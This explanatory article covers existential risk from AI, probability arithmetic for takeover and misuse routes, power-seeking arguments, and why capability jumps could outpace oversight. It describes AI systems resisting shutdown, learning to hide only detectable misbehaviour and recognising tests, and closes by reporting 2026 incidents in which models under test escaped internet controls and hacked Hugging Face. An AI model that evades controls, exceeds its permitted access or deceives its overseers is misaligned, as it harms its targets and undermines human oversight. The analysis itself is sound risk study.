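# Existential Risk from the AI Transition, and How to Revise One's View of It If Advanced AI Is Predicted to Be Imminent

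## What the question is and how to put it in numbers

Existential risk from the AI transition is the chance that the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work that now requires people. Some researchers rank the danger among the largest humanity has faced, while others think it is remote or too speculative to put in numbers. Several people who work on the most advanced systems say the transition is close. Anyone who already has a view of the risk then has to decide how much such a prediction should change it.

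### Existential catastrophe, takeover and the kinds of AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its vocabulary in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but neither would qualify, because humanity could recover. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts the outcomes that qualify by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one.

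Counting only extinction would be simpler but inadequate, as *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop supporting life, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. It also has to allow for descendants who no longer belong to our species, since gradual evolution into something else need not be a loss. Even with these changes, the definition leaves out cases that seem about as bad, such as an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take control of the whole world permanently. A broader definition can include such cases, but nobody can observe permanence. People living just after such a regime took power could not be certain that it would last, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

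AI takeover is a state in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people cannot stop them. It is one route to existential catastrophe, but people could also cause one using AI that obeys them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divides the experts' fears into humans turning very powerful AI into a weapon and humans losing control of it. The probability of takeover is also different from the probability of extinction, because the systems in charge might leave people alive, perhaps even comfortable. Greaves points out that even if AI without feelings replaced humanity, an impartial observer need not call the result an existential catastrophe if the AI then created large numbers of beings with good lives.

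Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the world are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Because the definition concerns only effects, a large number of cheap systems, each about as able as a competent professional, could qualify. Superintelligence is AI whose ability far exceeds that of the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Transformative AI might precede superintelligence by decades or by months, so a forecast of one should not be read as a forecast of the other.

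### Where the worry comes from

The idea that AI could threaten humanity is older than the technology. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and at some stage "take control". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen. He considered a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He still thought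 human survival depended on building it early. Bostrom's 2002 paper focused on the risk that such a machine would not stay under control. Among the ways humanity might end, it lists a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

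The argument reached the general public in September 2026. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within a day Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His warning drew notice partly because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The dispute over whether such scenarios are plausible intensified after several executives endorsed slowing development, according to Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put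 Humanity* (2026). In November *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That month Christiano also repeated his warning in a series of public lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Researchers can favour a slowdown without expecting a catastrophe, and prominent sceptics remain. The researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible scenario in which humanity disappears in the short term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

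### Why one "doom" figure cannot be set beside another

People in this debate often give their estimate as "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Axios notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

The difference can be large even within one person's views. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reports a single podcast interview in which Christiano put the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level at up to 50-50, and the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%. The two figures are consistent, because such a takeover is a narrower outcome than doom. But someone who read the 50% in one article and the 10% in another could easily think Christiano had changed his mind.

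Similar numbers can also mislead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10 to 25%, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the same company, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Antena 3. These figures overlap, but anyone who gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance must give the wider class of catastrophes over a longer period at least 10%, and may well give it far more. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the two men agree.

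An estimate is usable only if its author states the outcome, the period it covers, the date it was made and the conditions it assumes. A figure that assumes human-level AI will arrive will usually be higher than one that allows that it might never arrive, and a figure that assumes nobody tries to prevent the catastrophe will be higher than one that assumes serious efforts.

### When, how dangerous, and how much it matters

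Much of the debate about existential risk from AI treats three separate questions as one: when advanced AI will arrive, how dangerous it would be, and how much weight a danger of that size should get relative to everything else people care about.

Trends in capability, computing power and investment are evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, but they leave considerable uncertainty. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The degree of danger depends on how trained systems behave, whether people can detect bad behaviour and correct it, and what companies and governments do under pressure. How much the danger should count is a question of ethics and prudence, which no measurement of an AI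 system can settle.

An error about one question need not affect the answers to the others. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century, and Vernor Vinge's essay *The coming technological singularity* quotes this forecast. No such machine appeared. This counts against Good's sense of timing, and perhaps against confident forecasts of arrival in general, but it is not evidence about whether such a machine would be docile.

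Estimating timing and danger separately also shows what would change a person's mind. Suppose Anna is certain that transformative AI will arrive this century and thinks it would carry a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. Ben thinks it has only a 10% chance of arriving this century, but a 50% chance of causing existential catastrophe if it does. Both put the overall risk at 5%. If they learned for certain that transformative AI was coming this century, Anna's estimate would stay at 5% and Ben's would rise to 50%.

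### Credence, conditional risk and the sum rule

An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so its probability can't be estimated from the frequency of past cases. The probabilities in this debate are credences, meaning a person's degrees of belief in a claim. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses probability in nearly this sense, as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the evidence now available. He gives the example of someone outside a cave who cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside. For that person the cave is unsafe, even if it is in fact empty. By the same reasoning, his 2002 paper counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk, because some people at the time were concerned that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but that knowledge was not available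 to the people who had to decide whether to go ahead.

Axios quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, as telling CNN that anyone who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe "is really just making a wild guess". He has a point, though he has offered guesses of his own. A credence about AI catastrophe is less trustworthy than an insurer's mortality table, but stating one lets others examine which assumptions produced it and whether they are consistent.

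For that purpose the important quantity is conditional risk: the probability of existential catastrophe on the assumption that something else happens, such as the arrival of transformative AI within three years. Write C for existential catastrophe and A₁, A₂ and so on for the different ways in which the future might go. The total risk is then

P(C) = P(A₁) × P(C | A₁) + P(A₂) × P(C | A₂) + …

where P(C | A₁) is the conditional risk if A₁ comes about. In words, multiply the probability of each possibility by the conditional risk within it, and add the results. The possibilities must not overlap, and together they must cover every case. Someone who listed "within three years" and "this century" as separate possibilities would count the next three years twice.

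The same rule applies when the uncertainty is about an argument. Suppose a sceptic estimates the risk at one in a million, but allows a 1% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. That possibility adds 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, which brings the total to about one in 2,000, some 500 times the original estimate. Bostrom concludes more generally that when an analysis yields a very small probability, most of the risk may lie in the possibility that the analysis is wrong. This makes extremely low estimates hard to sustain, but it does not support high ones. Likewise, nobody can justify a figure such as the 99.99% that Axios attributes to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy without being almost that sure of the argument behind it.

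### An illustrative reader

A reader who has followed the debate may want a single figure for the chance of an existential catastrophe from an AI transition this century, whether through takeover, deliberate misuse or a permanent dictatorship. The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| When transformative AI arrives | Credence | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk |
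|---|---|---|---|
| Within three years | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Later this century | 60% | 8% | 4.8% |
| Not this century | 20% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.8% |

A reader could estimate the risk by imagining 1,000 futures that he or she regards as equally likely. In this example, transformative AI arrives within three years in 200 of them, and 30 of those (15%) end in existential catastrophe. It arrives later in the century in another 600, and 48 of those (8%) end in existential catastrophe. In the remaining 200, it does not arrive this century. The total is 78 catastrophes in 1,000 futures.

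The zero is a simplification. It leaves out the serious harm that AI could do even if it fell short of transformative, and the dangers that a transition after 2100 would bring. The gap between 15% and 8% reflects the reader's judgement that an early arrival would give people less time to learn how to control the systems. Someone who disagreed could put the same figure in both rows.

The reader could truthfully give three answers to a journalist who asked for a p(doom). The total risk is 7.8%. If transformative AI arrives this century, which has an 80% probability, the risk is just under 10% (7.8 divided by 80). If it arrives within three years, the risk is 15%. Early arrival has a 20% probability in the table but accounts for 38% of the total risk (3 divided by 7.8). Later arrival still contributes more to the total, so raising its conditional risk by half, from 8% to 12%, would add 2.4 percentage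 points, compared with 1.5 for raising the conditional risk for early arrival by half, from 15% to 22.5%.

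## Making a first estimate of the risk, step by step

No argument yet supports the illustrative reader's conditional risks of 15% if transformative AI arrives early and 8% if it arrives later. A common way to argue for such estimates is to break the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for a single scenario, in which AI systems that people have lost control of permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on such risks.

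### Carlsmith's six steps

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. They need not be superintelligent, since they could still be worse than humans at many other things.

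| Step, by 2070 | Probability if all earlier steps hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
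| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 80% for incentives reflects how useful planning is for much of the work people want AI to do. Carlsmith's main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised tools, none of which plans or understands much on its own, might do that work just as well.

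He is least sure about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. With current methods, developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, but they don't directly choose its objectives or understand them well, so a dangerous objective could remain. But training hard against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, testing should expose many problems, and companies that fear lawsuits have reason not to release a system they have doubts about. He puts the probability at 40%.

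If alignment is hard and the incentives are strong, somebody is likely to deploy a system that should have stayed in the laboratory, so Carlsmith puts the chance of serious damage at 65%. He leaves the other 35% largely because smaller accidents, or "warning shots", would give people a chance to respond. He doubts that they would be enough. Training a system not to lie may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect, and a more capable system is better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Accidents could therefore become rarer while the underlying problem stays the same. Even so, damage of $1 trillion, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control, and he gives only a 40% chance that it would grow that far.

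Dividing the 5.1% by the 65% probability that such systems become possible by 2070 gives 7.9%, the risk if they do. This is close to the illustrative reader's 8%, but the match is a coincidence, because the reader's figure covers several routes that Carlsmith leaves out.

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he used low and high values at every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Breaking the estimate into steps is more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a final number. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard, but accepts all his other numbers, gets 10% and disagrees with Carlsmith only about alignment.

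### Why an AI system might seek power

The steps on alignment and power-seeking both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals are easier to reach with more power, so agents with very different goals have a reason to seek it. A person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to protect a forest would both find money, allies and freedom from interference useful, even if neither valued these things for their own sake.

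An AI system with a flawed objective might work against the people trying to correct it, because correction would stop it from reaching that objective. This makes the scenario different from an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith observes, is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the idea on a mathematical footing. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. They define the power of a state s as

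Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily later rewards count, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s) is the total reward, discounted by γ, that the agent can collect starting from s if it always acts optimally. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has high power if the agent can reach good futures from it under many different reward functions.

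Suppose an agent can either enter a room with two states, between which it can move freely, or shut down permanently. If we shuffle the rewards among all three states in every possible way, most of the shuffles that make one option better than the other favour the room, because it has more states where a high reward could land. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result and concluded that, under most reward functions, agents would tend to avoid being shut down. They also conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

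### Objections, and what a defender can answer

The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that instrumental convergence supports much less than the people who rely on it suppose. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, and an agent that pursues some power may stop short of disempowering humanity. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe works only if a wide range of AI systems lack any such restraint.

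Misalignment alone isn't enough for a catastrophe either. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and induces tumours in every living person so that it can run trials. Thorstad replies that this fear was reasonable when people expected to write goals into machines as simple commands. He gave the same instruction to GPT-4o, a language model that was by then far from the best, and asked whether it would infect people to speed up the work. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

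He has three objections to the mathematics. First, an agent that avoids shutdown may not want to dominate anyone, since it might be keeping its options open to save whales. Second, the theorem implies an absurdly easy remedy, which is to replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most ways of shuffling the rewards will favour going there. Either this solves the problem, or counting states is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent will do. Third, shuffled rewards tell us little about the rewards that training will produce. Similarly, a decent person who could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her is unlikely to commit a crime, even though most of those options are crimes.

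A defender of Carlsmith's argument can point out that his steps require only that some deployed systems seek power and that their combined efforts disempower humanity. If millions of systems were at work, a small proportion of power-seeking ones might be enough, and none would need to aim at ruling the world. But the defender then has to explain why people, helped by all the systems that behave well, could not contain the others.

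The exchange with GPT-4o shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but not that it would act on it. The blogger Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, points out that in the past year AI systems have done things they admitted were wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases. He calls this evidence fairly weak, and breaking into a database is very different from seeking control over humanity. But it makes a model's statements about its own conduct less reassuring.

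Dreamland also depends on the unrealistic assumption that nothing outside can disturb an agent there. An earlier post, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), considers an AI that wants only to sit in a cave and think. Such an AI would still have a reason to defend the cave. Likewise, a real system that counted sheep would run on computers that people could switch off.

Thorstad's objection about training is much harder to answer. If it is right, we can infer little from the theorem about systems whose developers are deliberately trying to give them decent values, and the dispute becomes an empirical one about how well training works. He shows only that the main arguments for dangerous power-seeking fail, not that it is improbable. A reader persuaded by him could reasonably lower Carlsmith's probabilities for difficult alignment and damaging power-seeking, but would need a further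 argument to set them near zero. Halving both reduces the overall estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%.

### Routes that need no takeover by a single system

In Carlsmith's own scenario, people could lose their influence over the outcome even if no single AI system became dominant. Many systems with different goals could compete and bargain with one another while people had no say. He notes that chimpanzees are already in this position, since they have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it.

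People could also give away their influence through gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems that make them better or more cheaply. Each transfer may be sensible, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts this as an existential outcome only if people permanently lose both their influence and any realistic means of recovering it. Robins would not object even then, provided the systems treated people well, because as a utilitarian he cares only about pleasure and pain. Two people could therefore enter different numbers for this outcome even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

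With misuse, the AI does what its user wants. The system may need little autonomy, since a person supplies the goal and can carry out the plan. Killing everyone would still be difficult. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, people live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an attack that killed billions would need some further mechanism to reach the survivors. A permanent dictatorship would not require killing everyone, and a regime run by AI might not have to end, since it would not depend on a human ruler who will eventually die. Robins is not very worried, because he expects AI to create such abundance that even a greedy ruler would have little reason to oppress anyone. A ruler could still have ideological reasons, though, and Robins concedes that a rich society under religious extremists could still be a dystopia.

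Conflict is the hardest route to estimate. Rival superintelligent systems might go to war, with humanity as collateral damage, but Robins considers this too speculative to discuss. A more ordinary danger is that competition between companies, or between the United States and China, could lead each side to take less care over safety. Because this would make takeover and misuse more likely, it is hard to count as a separate route.

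### Adding routes without counting any twice

A terrorist might use an AI system that then escapes his control. This scenario involves both misuse and loss of control, so anyone who estimates the two risks separately and adds the results will count it twice.

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the problem by sorting futures according to what happens in them, whatever the cause. They first ask whether AI contributes to a disaster on the scale of civilisation. Some disasters of that size are recoverable, and some existential catastrophes, such as gradual disempowerment, can happen without one. If D stands for such a disaster and C for an existential catastrophe, the total is

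P(C) = P(D) × P(C | D) + P(C without D)

This is the sum rule with two cases that cannot overlap. It comes with no numerical estimates, but the illustrative reader can use it to reach the 8% estimate for a later arrival. Out of 1,000 futures in which transformative AI arrives later this century, the reader might suppose that 150 contain a civilisation-scale disaster, and that the loss is permanent in 50 of those. In another 30, there is no disaster, but people gradually and permanently lose their influence. That makes 80 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, or 8%.

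Of the 50 permanent disasters, perhaps 30 involve an AI takeover and 30 involve misuse, with 10 involving both. Adding the two routes would give 60, because it would count those 10 twice. Sorting by outcome counts each disaster once, however many causes it has, and so gives 50.

The same method helps in judging safeguards. Suppose a new measure prevents 80 of the 100 recoverable disasters and 10 of the 50 permanent ones. Total existential risk falls from 8% to 7%, but the share of disasters that are permanent rises from a third to two thirds, because 40 of the remaining 60 are permanent. Someone who looked only at that share would wrongly conclude that the measure had made things worse.

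### How multiplying steps can go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. People often estimate each step as if it were independent of the others, which can make the result far too small.

Suppose an argument has six steps, and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each step has an 80% chance of coming true if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. The chance that all six come true is therefore 26% if alignment is hard and close to zero if it is easy, which averages to 13%. Someone who instead averages the two cases at each step gives every step 50%, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%, about an eighth of the correct figure. This is too low because each step that comes true is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the later steps more likely. The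 correct probability is 50% for the first step, 68% for the second if the first comes true, and 76% for the third if the first two do.

Carlsmith did make his probabilities conditional on the earlier steps, but he warns that people find it hard to imagine being convinced of those steps, and so may assign too low a probability to the later ones. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. For example, an accident that cost $1 trillion might frighten governments into acting, which would make escalation to full disempowerment less likely. Ignoring that effect would make the risk estimate too high.

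The number of steps also affects the estimate, because many people hesitate to give any claim about the future a probability above 90%. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%, so an argument can look weaker just because its author explained it in more detail. To test for this, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was 4.6%, close to his original estimate, though he admits he was used to thinking in six steps by then.

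*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the more basic complaint that Carlsmith's framing may lead readers to underestimate the risk. Carlsmith lists what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while the reviewer would rather list what would have to go right for catastrophe to become very unlikely. If safety requires five independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, all five go right only 59% of the time, which leaves a 41% chance of failure. Which framing is better depends on whether the world is safe unless several things go wrong or unsafe unless several things go right, and that is much of what the two sides disagree about. Replacing the steps with a single overall guess would not settle this, because, as Carlsmith replies, such a guess can hide how many separate things have to be true.

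Leaving out routes also makes the estimate too low. If the illustrative reader forgot about gradual disempowerment, their estimate of the conditional risk for a later arrival would fall from 8% to 5%, and their estimate of the total risk this century from 7.8% to 6%. Carlsmith acknowledges that his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit his six steps, and he leaves out misuse.

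### A worked estimate from 2026

Robins's 2026 post includes some of the missing routes and arrives at a much higher figure. He takes the debate host Liron Shapira's list of reasons why AI might not lead to doom and gives each one a probability.

Robins gives a 95% chance that AI able to outperform people at all significant intellectual tasks will arrive by 2040, and a 99% chance that AI can go far beyond human intelligence. Together these give a 94% chance of superintelligence. Such a system would be safe if it could not do physical harm (1%), if its intelligence made it morally good (15%), if it had no wish to take over (25%) or if people had learned to align it (20%). The chance that all four protections fail is about 50%, so the chance of a dangerous superintelligence is 47.5%. Robins thinks people would fail to stop it in 70% of cases, and that it would almost certainly not spare them,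 which puts the risk from a hostile takeover at 32.9%. In another 46.6% of futures, superintelligence arrives but poses no such threat. He gives a 20% chance that things still go badly wrong in those futures, which adds 9.3 percentage points and brings the total risk to 42.2%.

This is about eight times Carlsmith's original figure. Most of the difference comes from Robins's higher estimate of the chance of catastrophe through takeover once the technology exists, which is 35% against Carlsmith's 7.9%. His greater confidence that the technology will arrive raises the estimate by a factor of only about 1.4. The rest comes from futures that go wrong without a hostile AI, which alone contribute more than Carlsmith's entire total.

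The 42.2% estimate is also based on the assumption that the four protections are independent. They probably overlap, because a morally good superintelligence presumably wouldn't want to take over. If the protections tended to fail together, the chance that all of them failed would be higher than 50%. It could be at most 75%, which is the chance that the protection most likely to work fails. At 75%, the total risk would be 54%.

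Robins then averages the 42.2% with the median estimate for 2050 from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions. Their estimate was 0.88%, and he gives it 60% of the weight, which produces the 17.42% in his title. However, the two numbers measure different things. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Humanity could recover from such an event, whereas a permanent dictatorship might kill far fewer people. Robins also calls the 60% largely arbitrary. A year earlier he had used 80%, which would have lowered the average to 9%.

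## Why a sudden jump in capability would raise the risk

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is lower than it would otherwise be because he hopes smaller accidents will prompt people to act in time. That hope is much weaker if AI systems go from harmless to dangerous before anyone can respond. Many arguments about existential risk therefore depend on how suddenly capabilities improve.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

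A capability jump is progress in a short time that would have taken many years at the earlier rate, so extrapolating from the earlier trend would fail to predict it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, gives the example of copying a human brain in software. Completing 99% of the work would probably produce nothing like 99% of a working mind, and the last 1% would make an enormous difference.

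Progress can also be very fast without a jump. In an intelligence explosion, capability could rise more and more steeply even though each system is only somewhat better than the one before. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, expects both an intelligence explosion and a jump around the point where AI reaches human level. Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still thinks the economy could come to double every few weeks or months. People who don't expect a jump may therefore still expect faster change than any in history.

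A steady trend can also have sudden effects when it crosses an important threshold. Computer chess is a good example because we can use players' ratings to calculate how sudden the effect is.

### How steady progress produced a sudden defeat in chess

According to the AI researcher Andy Jones, chess programs improved for 40 years by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard measure of a player's strength. In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90%.

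The Elo formula for the human's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the human's rating minus the computer's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An expected score of 0.9 requires a lead of about 382 points, and a score of 0.1 corresponds to a deficit of the same size. The computer therefore has to gain about 763 points to turn one into the other, which takes some 15 years at 50 points a year. For this to happen in ten years, as in Jones's account, the computer would have to gain about 76 points a year. At either rate, the result changes dramatically with no break in the trend.

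| Year | Human's lead in points | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 400 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 24 | −400 | 0.09 |
| 32 | −800 | 0.01 |

The computer gains 400 points in each eight-year period. The human's expected score falls by only 0.08 in the first period but by 0.41 in the second. Someone who looked only at results might conclude in year 8 that computers were still no threat. *step changes from steady progress*, a set of personal notes on the same example, describes the mistake as assuming that the time left will be about as long as the approach has been, when only a short crossing remains.

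AI systems could similarly overtake the people who oversee them. If catching attempts to evade oversight depends on relative ability, as winning at chess does, overseers might catch almost every attempt for years and then begin to miss many. Their past success would be weak evidence that they would continue to succeed.

The comparison has limits, because overseers, unlike a grandmaster, can use other AI systems to help them and can switch a system off. Anyone who followed the ratings rather than the results would also have had many years' notice, but faster progress shortens that notice. If the opponent's rating rose by 500 points a year, the grandmaster's expected score would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in about a year and a half.

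### The argument from jumps to catastrophe

The argument that a jump would raise existential risk has four steps, and only some of them need a break in the trend.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Developers test their safety methods on the systems they have, which are weaker than the ones to come | Neither a break nor unusual speed |
| A new system falls outside the range in which those methods have worked | A break, or a threshold that matters to the method |
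| Companies and governments have no time to react | Speed alone |
| One developer or AI system gains a decisive lead | Speed can be enough, but a break makes it much more likely |

A true break matters most at the second step. One approach to safety is to have trusted AI systems supervise slightly more capable ones. Suppose a system can reliably check another that is up to 10% more capable on some scale. Developers could then double capability in eight small steps, checking each new system with the one before. They could do this over eight years or, if the checks were quick enough, over eight months. But if capability doubled in a single jump, no trusted system would be close enough in capability to check the new one.

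*takes on takeoff*, a short post on why jumps matter, argues, among other things, that research done before a jump may not apply after it, and that successful tests on weaker systems could create a false sense of security. The post suggests that how much of the research still applies would depend on what had changed inside the system. If the system only had more of an ability that earlier systems already had, some of its properties might stay the same, and safety methods could rely on those. But a new technique that made the system think differently might leave developers with nothing to rely on.

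A particular safety method could also fail once a model crosses some threshold, even without a sudden jump in general ability. For example, a test that works only if the system can't tell it from real use might work on every model until one learned to recognise it. Developers who knew about this weakness could watch for the threshold, but they might not know about every threshold that matters.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the third step to driving. Before a driver reacts, the car travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the driver's reaction time, so even perfect brakes are no help if the obstacle is too close. Similarly, suppose a government needs 18 months to turn a warning into working rules. At the present pace, AI will advance by 18 months' worth of progress before the rules apply. At five times that pace, it would advance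 by what now takes seven and a half years, and the rules might suit only systems that developers had long since replaced.

AI Impacts also lists objections. AI could help people detect and respond to dangers faster, and if reaction time fell by as much as speed rose, the reaction distance would not change. This is plausible for tasks such as repairing software, but much less so for legislation or treaties, which depend on people reaching agreement. Another objection is that deliberate steering may not have much to do with whether civilisations survive. Finally, the argument seems to justify worry about many fast-moving technologies, so it may be a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

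The fourth step follows fairly naturally from a break, because one project would presumably make it first. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* concludes that the most capable AI would then probably be in one place at first. Fast progress could have a similar effect. If progress were ten times faster than today, a company's six-month lead over its rivals would equal five years of progress at the present pace. But the lead might not last, because progress could accelerate everywhere at once, and rivals could catch up if improvements spread easily from one AI system to another.

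A decisive lead would raise the risk in two ways. If the leading system had dangerous goals, no comparable system could help people contain it. If the system did what its developer wanted, the developer might be able to impose its will on everyone else.

### Why gradual progress could still end badly

People who expect gradual progress have a good reason for optimism. Weaker systems should fail in similar ways before stronger ones do, and with less harm. Developers can then study these failures and governments can write rules, so the next system can be safer. Several developers are also likely to have systems of similar ability, so no single failure would have to determine the outcome. If AI improved slowly enough for all this to happen, the second and third steps of the argument would usually not hold.

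But slower progress helps only if people use the extra time. A company that learns its methods are inadequate may carry on because it expects its competitors to do so. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that if the most cautious company stopped alone, it would fall out of the race and lose its influence over policy, and its ruin would teach others not to listen to warnings. The post therefore recommends that companies publicly support a coordinated slowdown instead. The gradual disempowerment described earlier also doesn't require fast progress, and there might never be a single accident alarming enough to stop it.

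The illustrative reader's 15% conditional risk for early arrival can include both possibilities. Suppose the reader thinks that, if transformative AI arrives within three years, there is a 25% chance that it comes through a capability jump. The reader puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 30% with a jump and 10% without one. The conditional risk is then

25% × 30% + 75% × 10% = 15%

Jumps account for half of this figure. A reader who became convinced that no jump would happen would lower the conditional risk to 10% and the total risk this century from 7.8% to 6.8%. A reader who became certain that an early arrival would involve a jump would raise the conditional risk to 30% and the total to 10.8%. These numbers are as invented as the original 15%, but they show that ruling out a jump need not remove most of the risk.

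### Whether the incidents of 2026 served as warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several AI models when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had broken into places they shouldn't have. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

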